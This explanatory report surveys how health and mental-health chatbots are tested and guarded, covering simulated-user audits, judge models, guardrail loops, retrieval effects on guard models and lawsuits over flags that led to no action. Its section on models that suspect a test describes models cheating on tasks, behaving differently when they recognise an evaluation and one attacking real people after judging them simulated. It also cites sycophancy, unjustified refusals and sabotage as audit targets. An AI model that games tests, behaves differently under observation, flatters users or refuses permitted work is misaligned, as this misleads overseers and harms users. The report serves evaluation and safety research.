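A conversation passes at 0.75, so an assistant that completed every goal and got full marks on three dimensions, but 0 for safety, would still pass with a score of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 5 = 0.8. Negi and colleagues made the weights adjustable, but a health chatbot needs a rule that fails any conversation with a grave safety failure, regardless of its other scores.

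The tests ran the prototype with six different language models. With the strategies, 82.7% of 2,895 conversations failed, compared with 19.2% of 5,655 without them. The share of conversations with a safety violation rose from 2.5% to 26.7%. The tests with strategies also used two driver personalities instead of one and allowed some conversations to run longer, so the strategies may not explain the whole increase. Neither failure rate predicts what ordinary drivers would experience, since few of them plan three stops under time pressure while changing the subject.

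The strategies mostly found known kinds of failure faster. All six failure types compared also appeared in unguided conversations, although bad planning appeared in only 0.6% of those, compared with 62.3% of guided ones. The strategies also often failed to produce the failures they targeted. For example, the safety probe most often produced a refusal that the judge considered unjustified. This is still useful to developers, because needless refusals are hard to find in other ways.

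### Petri and Bloom

Retiring a strategy after it exposes a failure lets a test find other failures, but the test then can't measure how often the first failure would have recurred. Anthropic released separate open-source tools for the two tasks, and Morrin and colleagues describe Petri as the tool for discovering failure modes and Bloom as the one for measuring them.

Petri, released in October 2025, uses an "auditor" model to simulate a range of scenarios for the model under test and a judge model to score the transcripts. It looks for behaviours such as deception, cooperation with harmful requests and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree). Anthropic first applied it to 14 models with 111 starting instructions and found a broad set of these behaviours. The company has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government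 research body, has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

Bloom examines one chosen behaviour in much more depth. The pharmacy might use Petri to find that its chatbot sometimes agrees with a customer's false suspicions, then use Bloom to estimate how often it does this before and after a change.

Petri's third version separates the auditor from the model under test, so developers can change either one alone. It also connects Petri with Bloom. An add-on called Dish runs tests with a model's real system prompt and the software that surrounds it in deployment. This matters for a modular system because testing the response model alone leaves out the input screen, the conversation state tracker and the output check.

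Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation non-profit, so that people will see the tool's results as neutral. The announcement mentions no such transfer for Bloom and still describes it as one of Anthropic's own tools.

### SIM-VAIL and thirty simulated users

SIM-VAIL applies Petri to mental health. Its name refers to "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops", in which replies that would comfort most people make a particular user's problem worse. The customer who was suspicious of her tablets would be in such a loop, because the chatbot gradually came to agree with her.

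*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used 30 simulated users, each with one of five vulnerabilities and one of six aims. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. The aims were to have a belief confirmed, get reassurance that made it easier to avoid something, rely on the chatbot emotionally, play down symptoms, get help with a risky action, or glorify distress. Three psychiatrists wrote the profiles and barred the simulated users from asking directly for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime, so that a chatbot could not pass just by refusing forbidden requests.

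Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user in three conversations with each of nine language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta. This produced 810 conversations of at most ten turns, with a median of eight. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on 39 dimensions, 13 of which concerned mental health. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored each turn separately.

Overall concern was highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with OCD. It was also high when users glorified extreme states, sought dependence or wanted help with something risky. Models gave less worrying replies to simulated users who had the same six aims but no mental health problem. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except at xAI, whose Grok 4 had the worst score.

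Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Its lead is somewhat suspect because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also simulated the users. When GPT-5 served as both simulated user and judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.90. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that favouritism within a model family did not cause its lead. But they repeated the audit only for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 1.90 and GPT-5's 3.02 come from different tests. Their conclusion is better supported by a check in which GPT-5.2 rescored all the original conversations, and its scores largely agreed with Claude Opus 4.5's (a correlation of 0.91).

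A single overall score also hides which kinds of harm occurred. Some conversations went wrong because of dependence and endless reassurance, and others because of stigma or support for harming people. Making a chatbot warmer might reduce one kind of harm and increase another, so the pharmacy would need to check for both after that change.

### How risk built up over the turns

The chatbots' replies became more concerning as the conversations went on, and this happened fastest with users in mania or psychosis. Weilnhammer and colleagues sorted the conversations into four groups by whether risk stayed low, rose gradually, jumped early and stayed high, or rose and then fell. The groups overlap, scoring about 0.32 on a measure of separation where 0 means overlapping and 1 means perfectly distinct.

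Part of the rise follows from the design, because the simulated users were instructed to provoke a safety failure, which encouraged persistence. An ordinary user may not keep pushing, although someone in a manic episode might push just as hard.

The judge scored each exchange without access to earlier turns, yet the average of these scores closely tracked the score for the whole conversation (correlation 0.87). Much of the danger was therefore visible in single exchanges once it had developed, and an output check applied to each message and its reply together might have caught many of SIM-VAIL's failures without a tracker. In the pharmacy customer's conversation, by contrast, every exchange looks harmless alone.

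Two further experiments tested the effect of intervening in a conversation. The researchers located the first reply in each conversation with a concern score of at least 7. They excluded Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had almost no such replies, and could use 482 of the other models' 720 conversations. In the first experiment, they rewrote the user's preceding message to be calmer, and the chatbot's reply became much less concerning. In the second, they kept the user's message but replaced the chatbot's reply with a safer one. Later replies also improved, and the difference lasted for the five turns they measured.

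The lasting difference was only about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale. Replacing one bad reply is still worthwhile because the user never reads it, but the replacement did little to change how these conversations developed. An output check in such a system would have to keep working on later turns or trigger a stronger response.

### From a failed conversation to a new guardrail

A failed test is useful only if developers act on it. They can change the component that caused the failure and repeat the test with the same characters, including the customer who is moving abroad, to check that the fix has not created false alarms.

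People did this work for Constitutional Classifiers++, with red-teamers testing one design after another. *Lattice* (Broadhurst, Safi et al., 2026) automated the whole cycle, using GPT-4o-mini for every step. Each of its guardrails is a written instruction that tells the language model what to look for in a conversation and when not to raise a flag.

Lattice starts with 100 conversations that people have labelled harmful or harmless. It simulates a three-turn version of each and checks whether any guardrail fires. When the guardrails miss a harmful conversation, Lattice broadens a related guardrail or writes a new one. When they flag a harmless conversation, it narrows the guardrail responsible. It also deletes guardrails that never fire, merges similar ones, and returns to the previous best set if F1 falls.

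Lattice began with 23 guardrails and ended with six, while its F1 rose from 82% to 93%. Its F1 was 91% on 652 new conversations from the same collection, compared with 87% for NeMo Guardrails, running on the same language model, and 66% for Llama Guard 3. Both of these systems missed more harmful conversations or raised more false alarms than Lattice. However, Lattice had an advantage because it had learned from examples labelled under the same rules as the test. One of its guardrails covers underage vaping and withholding information from clients, which a general guard model might reasonably ignore.

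In a second stage, Lattice updates the guardrails after release. It compares them with a general-purpose guardrail, and if only the general-purpose one flags a conversation, Lattice treats that conversation as a gap. A simulated attacker then creates variations of the conversation, and Lattice revises the guardrails to handle them. In a trial on 100 conversations about ethics, Lattice found 8 gaps, generated 24 test cases and made 5 updates. F1 rose from 86% to 93%.

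### When one judge both shapes and grades

Such a loop risks training the guardrail to imitate the judge. Suppose that 100 of the pharmacy's simulated conversations are unsafe and the judge labels 80 of them unsafe. The developers revise the guardrail until it flags exactly those 80. If the same judge grades the result, the measured sensitivity will be 100%, although the true figure is 80%.

A different judge might reveal the problem, but only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first judge's. If it also recognised 80 of the 100 conversations, but its mistakes were unrelated to the first judge's, it would recognise 64 of the 80 flagged conversations and 16 of the 20 unflagged ones. The measured sensitivity would then be 64 ÷ (64 + 16), or 80%, which is correct. If it missed the same 20 conversations as the first judge, the measured sensitivity would again be 100%.

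Lattice's first stage largely avoids this problem because people labelled the 652 test conversations. The evidence for its second stage is much weaker. Broadhurst and colleagues call the 100 ethics conversations unlabelled, but calculating F1 requires labels, and the paper doesn't explain where they came from. If they came from the original collection, the process had more human help than "unlabelled" suggests. If they came from the general-purpose guardrail, the rise to 93% could mean mainly that the new guardrails agree with it more often.

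According to the paper's text, Lattice checks each update on held-out conversations, but the printed algorithm measures F1 before and after on the same 100 conversations that prompted the updates. In a sample that small, correctly flagging about six more conversations could raise F1 by seven points. The second stage also can't find harmful conversations that both the general-purpose and the specific guardrails miss, and such shared misses are more likely when the same model runs both.

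SIM-VAIL provides direct evidence of a related bias. Four of the nine models tested also served as judges, and they gave their own replies lower concern scores than other judges did. They showed no general leniency towards models from the same company. The bias may have affected the scores for individual turns, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its own replies there.

Developers can reduce the risk of circular grading by using one judge to find failures and another, from a different company, to grade the repair. They also need a set of human-labeled conversations that they never use to revise guardrails. The human labels matter most because judges from different companies may still have learned similar mistakes.

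### How far judges agree with people

The usual test of a judge model compares its agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. The judges in both studies did well by that standard.

| Study | Measure of agreement | Judge and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-car assistant | Weighted kappa | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| SIM-VAIL, single turns | Correlation | 0.49 | 0.41 |

Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The two rows use different measures, so only figures within the same row can be compared.

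Negi and colleagues compared their judge with 12 people who each scored 37 conversations. The judge's F1 on the pass-or-fail verdict was 0.94, but a judge that marked every conversation as a failure would have scored 0.91 if those conversations failed about as often as the guided ones in the main experiment and F1 measured the detection of failures. The kappa is more informative because it corrects for agreement by chance.

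For SIM-VAIL, 27 doctors gave 488 ratings of 375 exchanges. A correlation of 0.49 with the judge is only moderate, but the doctors agreed with each other even less. Some of the disagreement was noise in the individual ratings, and a standard correction divides by the square root of the doctors' agreement with each other:

0.49 ÷ √0.41 ≈ 0.77.

This figure estimates how well the judge would correlate with the average rating of a very large panel of such doctors, if their errors were independent. It is respectable for ranking chatbots over hundreds of conversations, but neither the judge nor a single doctor looks reliable enough to decide whether one particular reply was dangerous.

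The correction can't remove mistakes that the doctors share, and they may not have had the right expertise. None reported being a psychiatrist. Six were general practitioners, three had no specialty, one was an anaesthetist and 17 didn't disclose a specialty. A psychiatrist, Weilnhammer, scored 270 whole conversations and agreed with the judge fairly well (0.73, where 1 is perfect), but he had helped write the simulated users.

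In SIM-VAIL, the judge stayed largely consistent when its instructions were reworded, and it almost always told deliberately bad replies from deliberately good ones. Its ratings of borderline replies are harder to validate because doctors themselves disagree about such replies, so there is no settled answer to compare the ratings with.

### Simulated users and real ones

The 27 doctors also rated how realistic the simulated users' messages were. They said 44% seemed genuine, another 36% were broadly plausible, and only 1% were clearly artificial. However, they read one exchange at a time, so they could not judge whether a real person would have behaved that way throughout a ten-turn conversation.

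Real conversations can also be far longer. Morrin and colleagues point out that harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks, and describe a 16-year-old in California who exchanged more than 3,000 messages with ChatGPT about his mental health and suicidal thoughts before he died by suicide. They recommend checking short tests against longer ones and against real transcripts. In a 40-turn test that OpenAI published in October 2025, an older version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the conversation grew longer, while a newer version was more stable. A ten-turn test could have missed most of that difference.

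To test the case of the pharmacy's weekly customer, a simulated user would have to close the window and come back in a new session, perhaps after a month of simulated time. A loop that starts over with each conversation, as SIM-VAIL's does, can't test whether the chatbot should have remembered her.

Even a perfect transcript doesn't show what happened to the person. Two people can write almost the same words in very different states of mind, and Morrin and colleagues note that psychiatrists' highest-risk patients are sometimes those who say the least. A judge may also give a chatbot a good score for ending a conversation as soon as somebody mentions suicide. Research on psychotherapy and crisis lines gives reason to worry about such endings, although it doesn't establish how they affect chatbot users. Morrin and colleagues propose asking people after short conversations how certain and how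 agitated they feel, and linking transcripts to health records with the users' consent. This would take much longer than simulation, but it could show whether a better score means fewer people come to harm.

### Models that suspect a test

A test is less informative if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. Recent models often recognise tests. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

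A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting differently. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to look for cases where this awareness changed the model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's automated audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

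Two experiments tried to measure the effect by telling models about the test, and their results seem at first to conflict. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings and obstacles during long tasks. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large difference, improving results if the stated purpose was correct and worsening them if it was wrong. By contrast, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while the earlier Fable 5.1 cheated in 53%, down from 57%.

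The results may be compatible, because the added line strongly hinted at the benchmark's purpose by saying that it measured "agent behaviour". The models also differed, and the Fable experiment was quick and its author calls it tentative. If the purpose is what matters, a simulated user who sounds slightly artificial may damage a test less than a scenario that makes it obvious what the developers hope to find.

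Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot said that it was part of an audit. This is mildly reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and nobody examined these models' internal activity. The experiments on test awareness mostly involved models using tools to carry out tasks, so we don't know how much this awareness affects replies to a distressed user.

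Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave better. All six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, apparently because some misread what the tests were about. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. They had studied a model that attacked real people during a security test after wrongly reasoning that they were simulated.

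If the pharmacy's chatbot gives a dangerous reply in a simulation, the pharmacy therefore has good reason to look for the cause, even if real customers would get such replies less often than simulated ones. There is more reason to be cautious about a test that finds no dangerous replies, especially if it ran without the chatbot's real system prompt and safety modules.

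## What modules pass to one another, and what is lost

Suppose the pharmacy's tracker correctly flags the customer's session at the eighth message. The flag goes to the inbox of a pharmacist who left at six and won't open it until nine the next morning. The response model receives only the customer's question and quotes the package leaflet. Each module would pass its own test, since the flag was correct and the leaflet is accurate. The failure is in the interface between them, meaning what one module passes to the next, in what form and how soon.

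A tracker can pass on its finding in several forms, and each leaves something out.

| Form | Example | What the response model still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Unsafe | Whether the danger is suicide or a forged prescription |
| Category and score | Self-harm, 0.48 | The reasons for concern |
| Note | Lost her job, sleeps badly, wants two months of tablets | What to do about it |
| Instruction | Answer the question, then ask whether she is safe | Any way to tell that the tracker was wrong |

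Thresholds also discard information. The customer's eighth message scores below the input screen's threshold, so the next module receives "no flag", as it does after a question about closing time. If the screen passed on the score, the tracker could combine it with the earlier warning signs.

### From a flag to a reply: the Sword Health study

The health company Sword Health has tested the last form in the table, an instruction. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, describe a safety layer that sits outside the response model and works in three steps:

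1. A classifier with 4 billion parameters reads each new message together with the whole conversation before it, and labels it safe, self-harm or harm to others. The developers tuned it to miss as little as possible.
2. If the classifier flags the message, a "pass-gate" checks the flag against a written policy. The pass-gate is GPT-5-chat with its own prompt. It dismisses figures of speech, academic discussion, and accounts of past events with no sign of current risk.
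3. If the pass-gate confirms the risk, software adds a crisis protocol to the response model's prompt before the model replies. The protocol asks for support, an acknowledgement of what the user has said, and suitable crisis advice. When the signs are ambiguous, it tells the model to ask a question first.

A short-term record keeps the protocol in force on later turns, so the model doesn't start it afresh after every message.

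To test the layer, the researchers turned Reddit posts about mental health into 200 simulated patients, who talked with GPT-5-chat and with the open model Qwen3.5-27B. At the first confirmed flag, each conversation split into two branches, one with the protocol and one without it. Both branches had the same history before the split, so later differences come from the layer or from the randomness of language models. After removing duplicates and two failed runs, the researchers had 662 conversations with 9,348 turns. Five licensed psychologists, who did not know that the study compared two conditions, marked the turns that showed risk and graded how the chatbot handled it. The table shows the estimated percentage of conversations with each grade.

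| Response to the risk | GPT-5-chat alone | GPT-5-chat with layer | Qwen alone | Qwen with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper escalation | 62.9 | 88.5 | 28.3 | 87.5 |
| Too weak | 31.5 | 6.2 | 63.9 | 4.3 |
| Too strong | 3.9 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| None | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

The unaided models rarely ignored the risk. They usually failed by responding incompletely, such as by listing general resources when the user needed direct advice, or by returning to ordinary conversation too soon. A more sensitive detector that sent the model only a warning might have changed little, because the models mostly lacked guidance on what to do next.

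The experiment can't confirm this because it compared the full layer only with no layer. A third version could have given the response model the label without the protocol. A fourth could have kept the protocol in the system prompt at all times, which would have shown whether the two detection steps were needed.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain, especially for GPT-5-chat, which gained 25.6 percentage points (95% interval 7.2 to 50.0). Qwen gained 59.2 points (39.3 to 73.5). The psychologists agreed only moderately on what counted as proper escalation (0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and even less on whether the chatbot had kept its rapport with the user (0.30). By their ratings, the protocol made no clear difference to GPT-5-chat's rapport and slightly improved Qwen's.

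### Late flags and disputed ones

The layer detected 92% of the unsafe conversations, but only 57% of the individual turns that the psychologists considered unsafe. Much of the gap comes from late flags. Of 264 unsafe conversations with the layer switched on, it first flagged 146 on the same turn as the first psychologist to flag them, 5 earlier, 37 one turn late and 55 at least two turns late. It never flagged the other 21. In the 113 conversations (43%) that it flagged late or not at all, the response model therefore answered the first sign of risk without the protocol.

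Some of that delay reflects the strict standard, because one psychologist's judgment was enough to set the turn from which the delay was measured. When several psychologists found a conversation unsafe, they chose the same starting turn only 61% of the time. Still, a two-turn delay matters more in some conversations than in others. The pharmacy's customer showed the clearest sign of risk in her last message, so a flag two turns later would have come after she had left the conversation.

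The results for harm to others depend heavily on how many psychologists must agree that a conversation is unsafe. The main analysis required only one, and by that rule 84% of the layer's flags for harm to others were correct. When Areias and colleagues required a majority, the figure fell to 55%, while the results for self-harm hardly changed. The flags for harm to others would be a poor basis for calling the police, because nearly half of them concerned people whom most of the psychologists did not consider a threat.

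The layer also flagged 15% of the safe conversations. If 1 conversation in 100 were unsafe, about 6% of the flagged conversations would be unsafe. That share should be higher at a pharmacy whose conversations are mostly about deliveries, because even the safe conversations in this test were about mental health. The psychologists graded responses only where they had found risk, so the study can't show how the protocol affects someone who didn't need it.

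Nine of the ten authors list Sword Health as an affiliation, and all the patients were simulated. Psychologists from outside the company did all the grading, which many studies leave to a judge model, and this is the study's best protection against bias. However, the protocol's wording may have revealed which replies came from the protected version.

### What 20,000 real conversations add

Ash, a mental-health chatbot from the company Slingshot AI, connects detection and reply much more loosely. Its conversational model is trained to recognise suicide risk and offer crisis contacts. A separate classifier reads the user's messages without access to the model's replies, and a slower language model checks its flags. If the second check confirms a risk, the app displays a banner with crisis contacts, and the system monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns.

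The banner appears regardless of what the conversational model writes, so one module can make up for the other's mistake. If a user mentions a suicide attempt from ten years ago, Ash can go on talking about it normally while the banner offers help in case the user is in danger now. But a user in real danger may see a banner about suicide next to a reply that doesn't address the danger.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, audited this arrangement on 20,000 real conversations that users had agreed to share. A judge model checked each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When it found signs the classifier had missed, two psychologists read the transcript, and a third settled disagreements.

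| Step | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Positive readings required | At least 1 of 4 | At least 3 of 4 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| Ash gave crisis contacts | 42 | 35 |
| No crisis contacts | 3 | 0 |

The classifier missed 80 confirmed cases, and in 77 of them the conversational model offered crisis contacts on its own. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the session. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline until two sessions later. In the third, Ash calmed the user without mentioning crisis services, though it had recommended them a week earlier and did so again three days later. That user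 later wrote that the urge to self-harm had gone away after the conversation.

One of the cases that only the conversational model caught shows how information can be lost between modules. A user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm or suicidal thoughts and colours for how strong they were. Later messages contained only the symbols. The classifier didn't react to them because it lacked the earlier explanation, but Ash's model connected the symbols with that explanation and gave crisis contacts.

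Stamatis and colleagues put the failure rate at 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations the judge flagged. That denominator is too large, because the psychologists found no risk in 264 of the 800. If every case the classifier caught was genuine, 536 flagged conversations involved real risk, and the system failed in 3 of them, or 0.56%. On the same assumption, the classifier alone missed 15%.

Both rates could be too low, because nobody read the conversations that the judge passed. The lack of failures in December is also weak evidence of improvement, because fewer conversations may have qualified for review. In September, one positive reading out of four was enough to send a conversation to the psychologists, but in December three were needed, so an ambiguous "SH" might not have reached them.

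The audit checked whether crisis contacts appeared, a lower standard than the one Areias and colleagues used. Their psychologists could grade a reply as too weak if it listed general resources when the user needed direct advice. Some of the 77 replies that supplied crisis contacts in missed cases might have received that grade. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI. The transcripts are private, so outsiders can't regrade the replies.

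### One harmless document

Ash's classifier had too little context, but a module can also receive too much. The pharmacy's chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it looks up a leaflet and adds the text to the customer's question before answering. A guard model placed after that step reads the question and the leaflet together.

In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) measured how often adding passages to a request changes a guard model's verdict. They gave five guard models 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five passages from Wikipedia. The passages were harmless, so a reliable guard model would have given the same verdict both times.

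On average, the verdict changed for 10.9% of requests, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 did worst, changing its verdict on 24% of requests. About nine in ten of those changes were mistakes, so it missed roughly 19 percentage points more of the harmful requests than before. When the models judged replies instead of requests, 8.4% of verdicts changed. She and colleagues checked 150 of those changes by hand and found 64% were for the worse.

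A single passage caused most of the changes in verdict. When checking replies, gpt-oss-20b changed 12.4% of its verdicts with one passage and 15.5% with eight. Passages chosen at random had a similar effect to relevant ones, though usually somewhat weaker on replies. The problem therefore differs from the dilution Chen and colleagues found, which grew steadily worse as the text got longer.

The retrieved passages seem to make the guard model more likely to judge anything safe. On 1,569 safe requests that resembled harmful ones, about two-thirds of the changed verdicts went from a false alarm to a correct "safe". An operator who tested the guard model only on harmless traffic might conclude that retrieval had improved it.

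She and colleagues tried two remedies. When gpt-oss-120b reasoned for longer, its verdicts changed less often, but only by about 0.5 percentage points for requests and 1.5 for replies. Telling the guard models to ignore retrieved documents also helped a little, but for four of the five input screens, a larger share of the remaining changes were mistakes.

Changing the interface is probably better than either. The input screen can check the customer's message before the software attaches anything. After the response model drafts a reply, one check can assess the message and reply for harm without the leaflet, while another uses the leaflet to verify the dose. The documents still need their own check, such as the one in NeMo Guardrails, in case somebody has planted instructions in them.

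### Replacing the response model

The Sword Health study supports the idea that developers can keep a safety module when they change the response model, since the same layer brought two very different models to almost the same rate of proper escalation (88.5% and 87.5%). Qwen gained more because it started much lower.

She and colleagues collected replies from eight language models and found that the stability of a guard model's verdicts depended on which model had written the reply. Llama Guard 2 and 4 changed their verdicts least on replies from Google's Gemma 7B, but gpt-oss-20b changed its verdicts most on those same replies. A developer can't tell in advance whether a new response model will make an existing output check more or less reliable.

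The two findings are compatible because the modules did different jobs. Sword Health's classifier screens users' messages for risk, and users write much the same things whichever model answers. An output check is applied to the model's replies, which change when the model does. After changing its response model, the pharmacy should therefore retest the output check first, using replies from the new model.

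The safety layer can also change while the response model stays the same. Sword Health's pass-gate is GPT-5-chat, a commercial model, and Areias and colleagues point out that their layer's parts depend on the models they use. They fixed the version for their study. If a supplier updates the model automatically, an operator's pass-gate might start dismissing more flags even though nobody at the company has changed the system.

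Instructions have versions too, and changing them can alter the response to a flag even when the classifier stays the same. Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over their son's death, alleges that OpenAI made such a change in May 2024. Earlier guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse when users brought up self-harm. According to the parents, the new ones told it to give such users space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". The old rule was also flawed, because a suicidal person needs an answer. But a detector that worked well with one rule needs to be tested again with the other, because the same flag leads to a different reply.

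### When a check gives no verdict

Guard models sometimes return nothing that the next module can use. When She and colleagues set gpt-oss-20b to reason at length, it hit its output limit before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. A fail-closed system then sends the user nothing, while a fail-open one continues as if the check had passed.

If the pharmacy handled 10,000 messages a day with this guard model, about 2,000 would get no verdict. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. At that rate, five of the pharmacy's daily messages would contain them, and on average one of the five would get no verdict. A fail-closed screen would send an error message to that customer and to 1,999 people asking about prescriptions and deliveries. A fail-open screen would answer all 2,000, including anyone who wanted help forging a prescription.

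For someone in crisis, an unscreened answer is probably better than none. In the Sword Health study, the unaided models failed to respond to the risk in fewer than 2% of unsafe conversations, though their responses were often too weak. Ash's model offered crisis contacts in 77 of the 80 cases that its classifier missed. Neither study tested what happens when a module is switched off, so this evidence is indirect and applies only to response models with reasonable safety training.

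The pharmacy's third choice is to send a prepared message, which needs no model. The message could apologise for a technical problem and give the pharmacy's telephone number and a crisis line. Most of the 2,000 customers would not need the crisis line, but they would lose little by seeing it. If a draft reply states a dose, the pharmacy should hold it back until the output check works again and tell the customer to ring the pharmacist.

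The right default also depends on what the earlier modules have found. If Sword Health's pass-gate stopped working, its classifier would still flag messages, and the system could add the crisis protocol to the prompt without confirmation. This would cause more false alarms, but they would usually lead only to an unnecessary question. Dismissing unconfirmed flags would be worse, because the system would then omit the protocol even when the classifier had detected a crisis.

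Either rule requires the interface to have a separate value for "no verdict". Programmers can easily write code that records an unreadable answer as "safe", and then the logs show no unsafe messages for the time the guard model was down. With a separate value, the pharmacy can count the failures and screen the missed messages later, when it may still be able to reach a customer in danger.

### Who acts on a flag

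Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents' lawsuit against OpenAI is mainly about safety flags that they allege led to no action. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages in his ChatGPT conversations for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The parents allege that the systems never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted text.

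The last image Adam uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk, according to the complaint. His parents argue that months of earlier messages had made its meaning plain. If their account is right, the image classifier had the same problem that Ash's classifier had with the coded symbols, because it scored the image without the conversation that explained it.

OpenAI denies responsibility. It told the court that Adam had shown risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

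The two sides' figures are compatible. A chatbot can recommend help a hundred times if each flag affects only the next reply and no module keeps count. After the tenth recommendation, there was good reason to think that an eleventh would not be enough. A simple counter could have passed the case to a person at that point, though this might not have saved him.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, people reviewed the flag raised by OpenAI's automated systems. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reported for NPR that, according to one of the lawsuits, the systems flagged a user's account in June 2025 for planning gun violence. OpenAI deactivated the account, but the user opened another. In February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then killed herself. OpenAI says it learned of the second account only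 after the shooting.

Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that it considered alerting the police and did not. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting them. People who were at the school allege that the company's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the public relations team overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that the head of that team had been involved, and denied that public relations had played any part.

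The province makes a similar allegation in its own suit, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reported that OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' suits in September 2026. In December a federal judge ordered OpenAI to disclose the shooter's ChatGPT records with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The records may help show how strong the warning signs were.

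Even in OpenAI's version of events, information was lost when the user changed accounts. The ban covered only her first account. After she registered again, no module that processed her messages had a record of the first flag. Banning a dangerous user can therefore make her harder to follow, unless the company can recognise her when she returns.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) sets out how the company handles such cases. Automated systems flag an account or conversation for trained reviewers, who read it in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. If investigators find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police, even if the user has not named a target, a weapon or a time. The company also tries to find a banned user's other accounts. For people at risk of harming themselves, the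 document describes alerts to parents and a planned feature that would let adults name a trusted contact.

The order of these steps is sensible, but OpenAI sets no time limit for any of them and does not publish how many flags reach each one. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a case about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argues it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told NPR that the people who check these safety systems also profit from them. He wants an independent authority with the power to enforce rules.

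A pharmacy has no investigations team, and it couldn't ask its staff to read every flag. The screen in the earlier example raised 2,090 flags per 100,000 messages. At three minutes each, reading them would take about 105 hours, or 15 seven-hour working days. The chatbot has to handle most flags itself, for instance by asking the customer how she is, and bring in a person only when her answer is worrying or the screen keeps flagging her messages.

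Along with the score, the pharmacist on duty should get the messages that led to the flag, the chatbot's replies and a deadline. If she doesn't respond in time, the case should go to a named colleague. At night, when nobody is on duty, the chatbot should tell the customer that no one will read her messages before morning and give her the number of a crisis line that is open at that hour. It shouldn't tell her that it has alerted the staff.

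## Whether separate modules fail separately

The pharmacy's chatbot has an input screen, a tracker and an output check, so one may catch a danger that another misses. Developers often estimate this protection by multiplying the modules' miss rates. If each module misses 10% of unsafe cases, they reason, all three will miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

The argument has three premises:

1. Each module misses only some of the unsafe cases.
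2. The misses are independent, so a case that escapes one module is no more likely than any other to escape the next.
3. One module's flag is enough to bring about a safe response.

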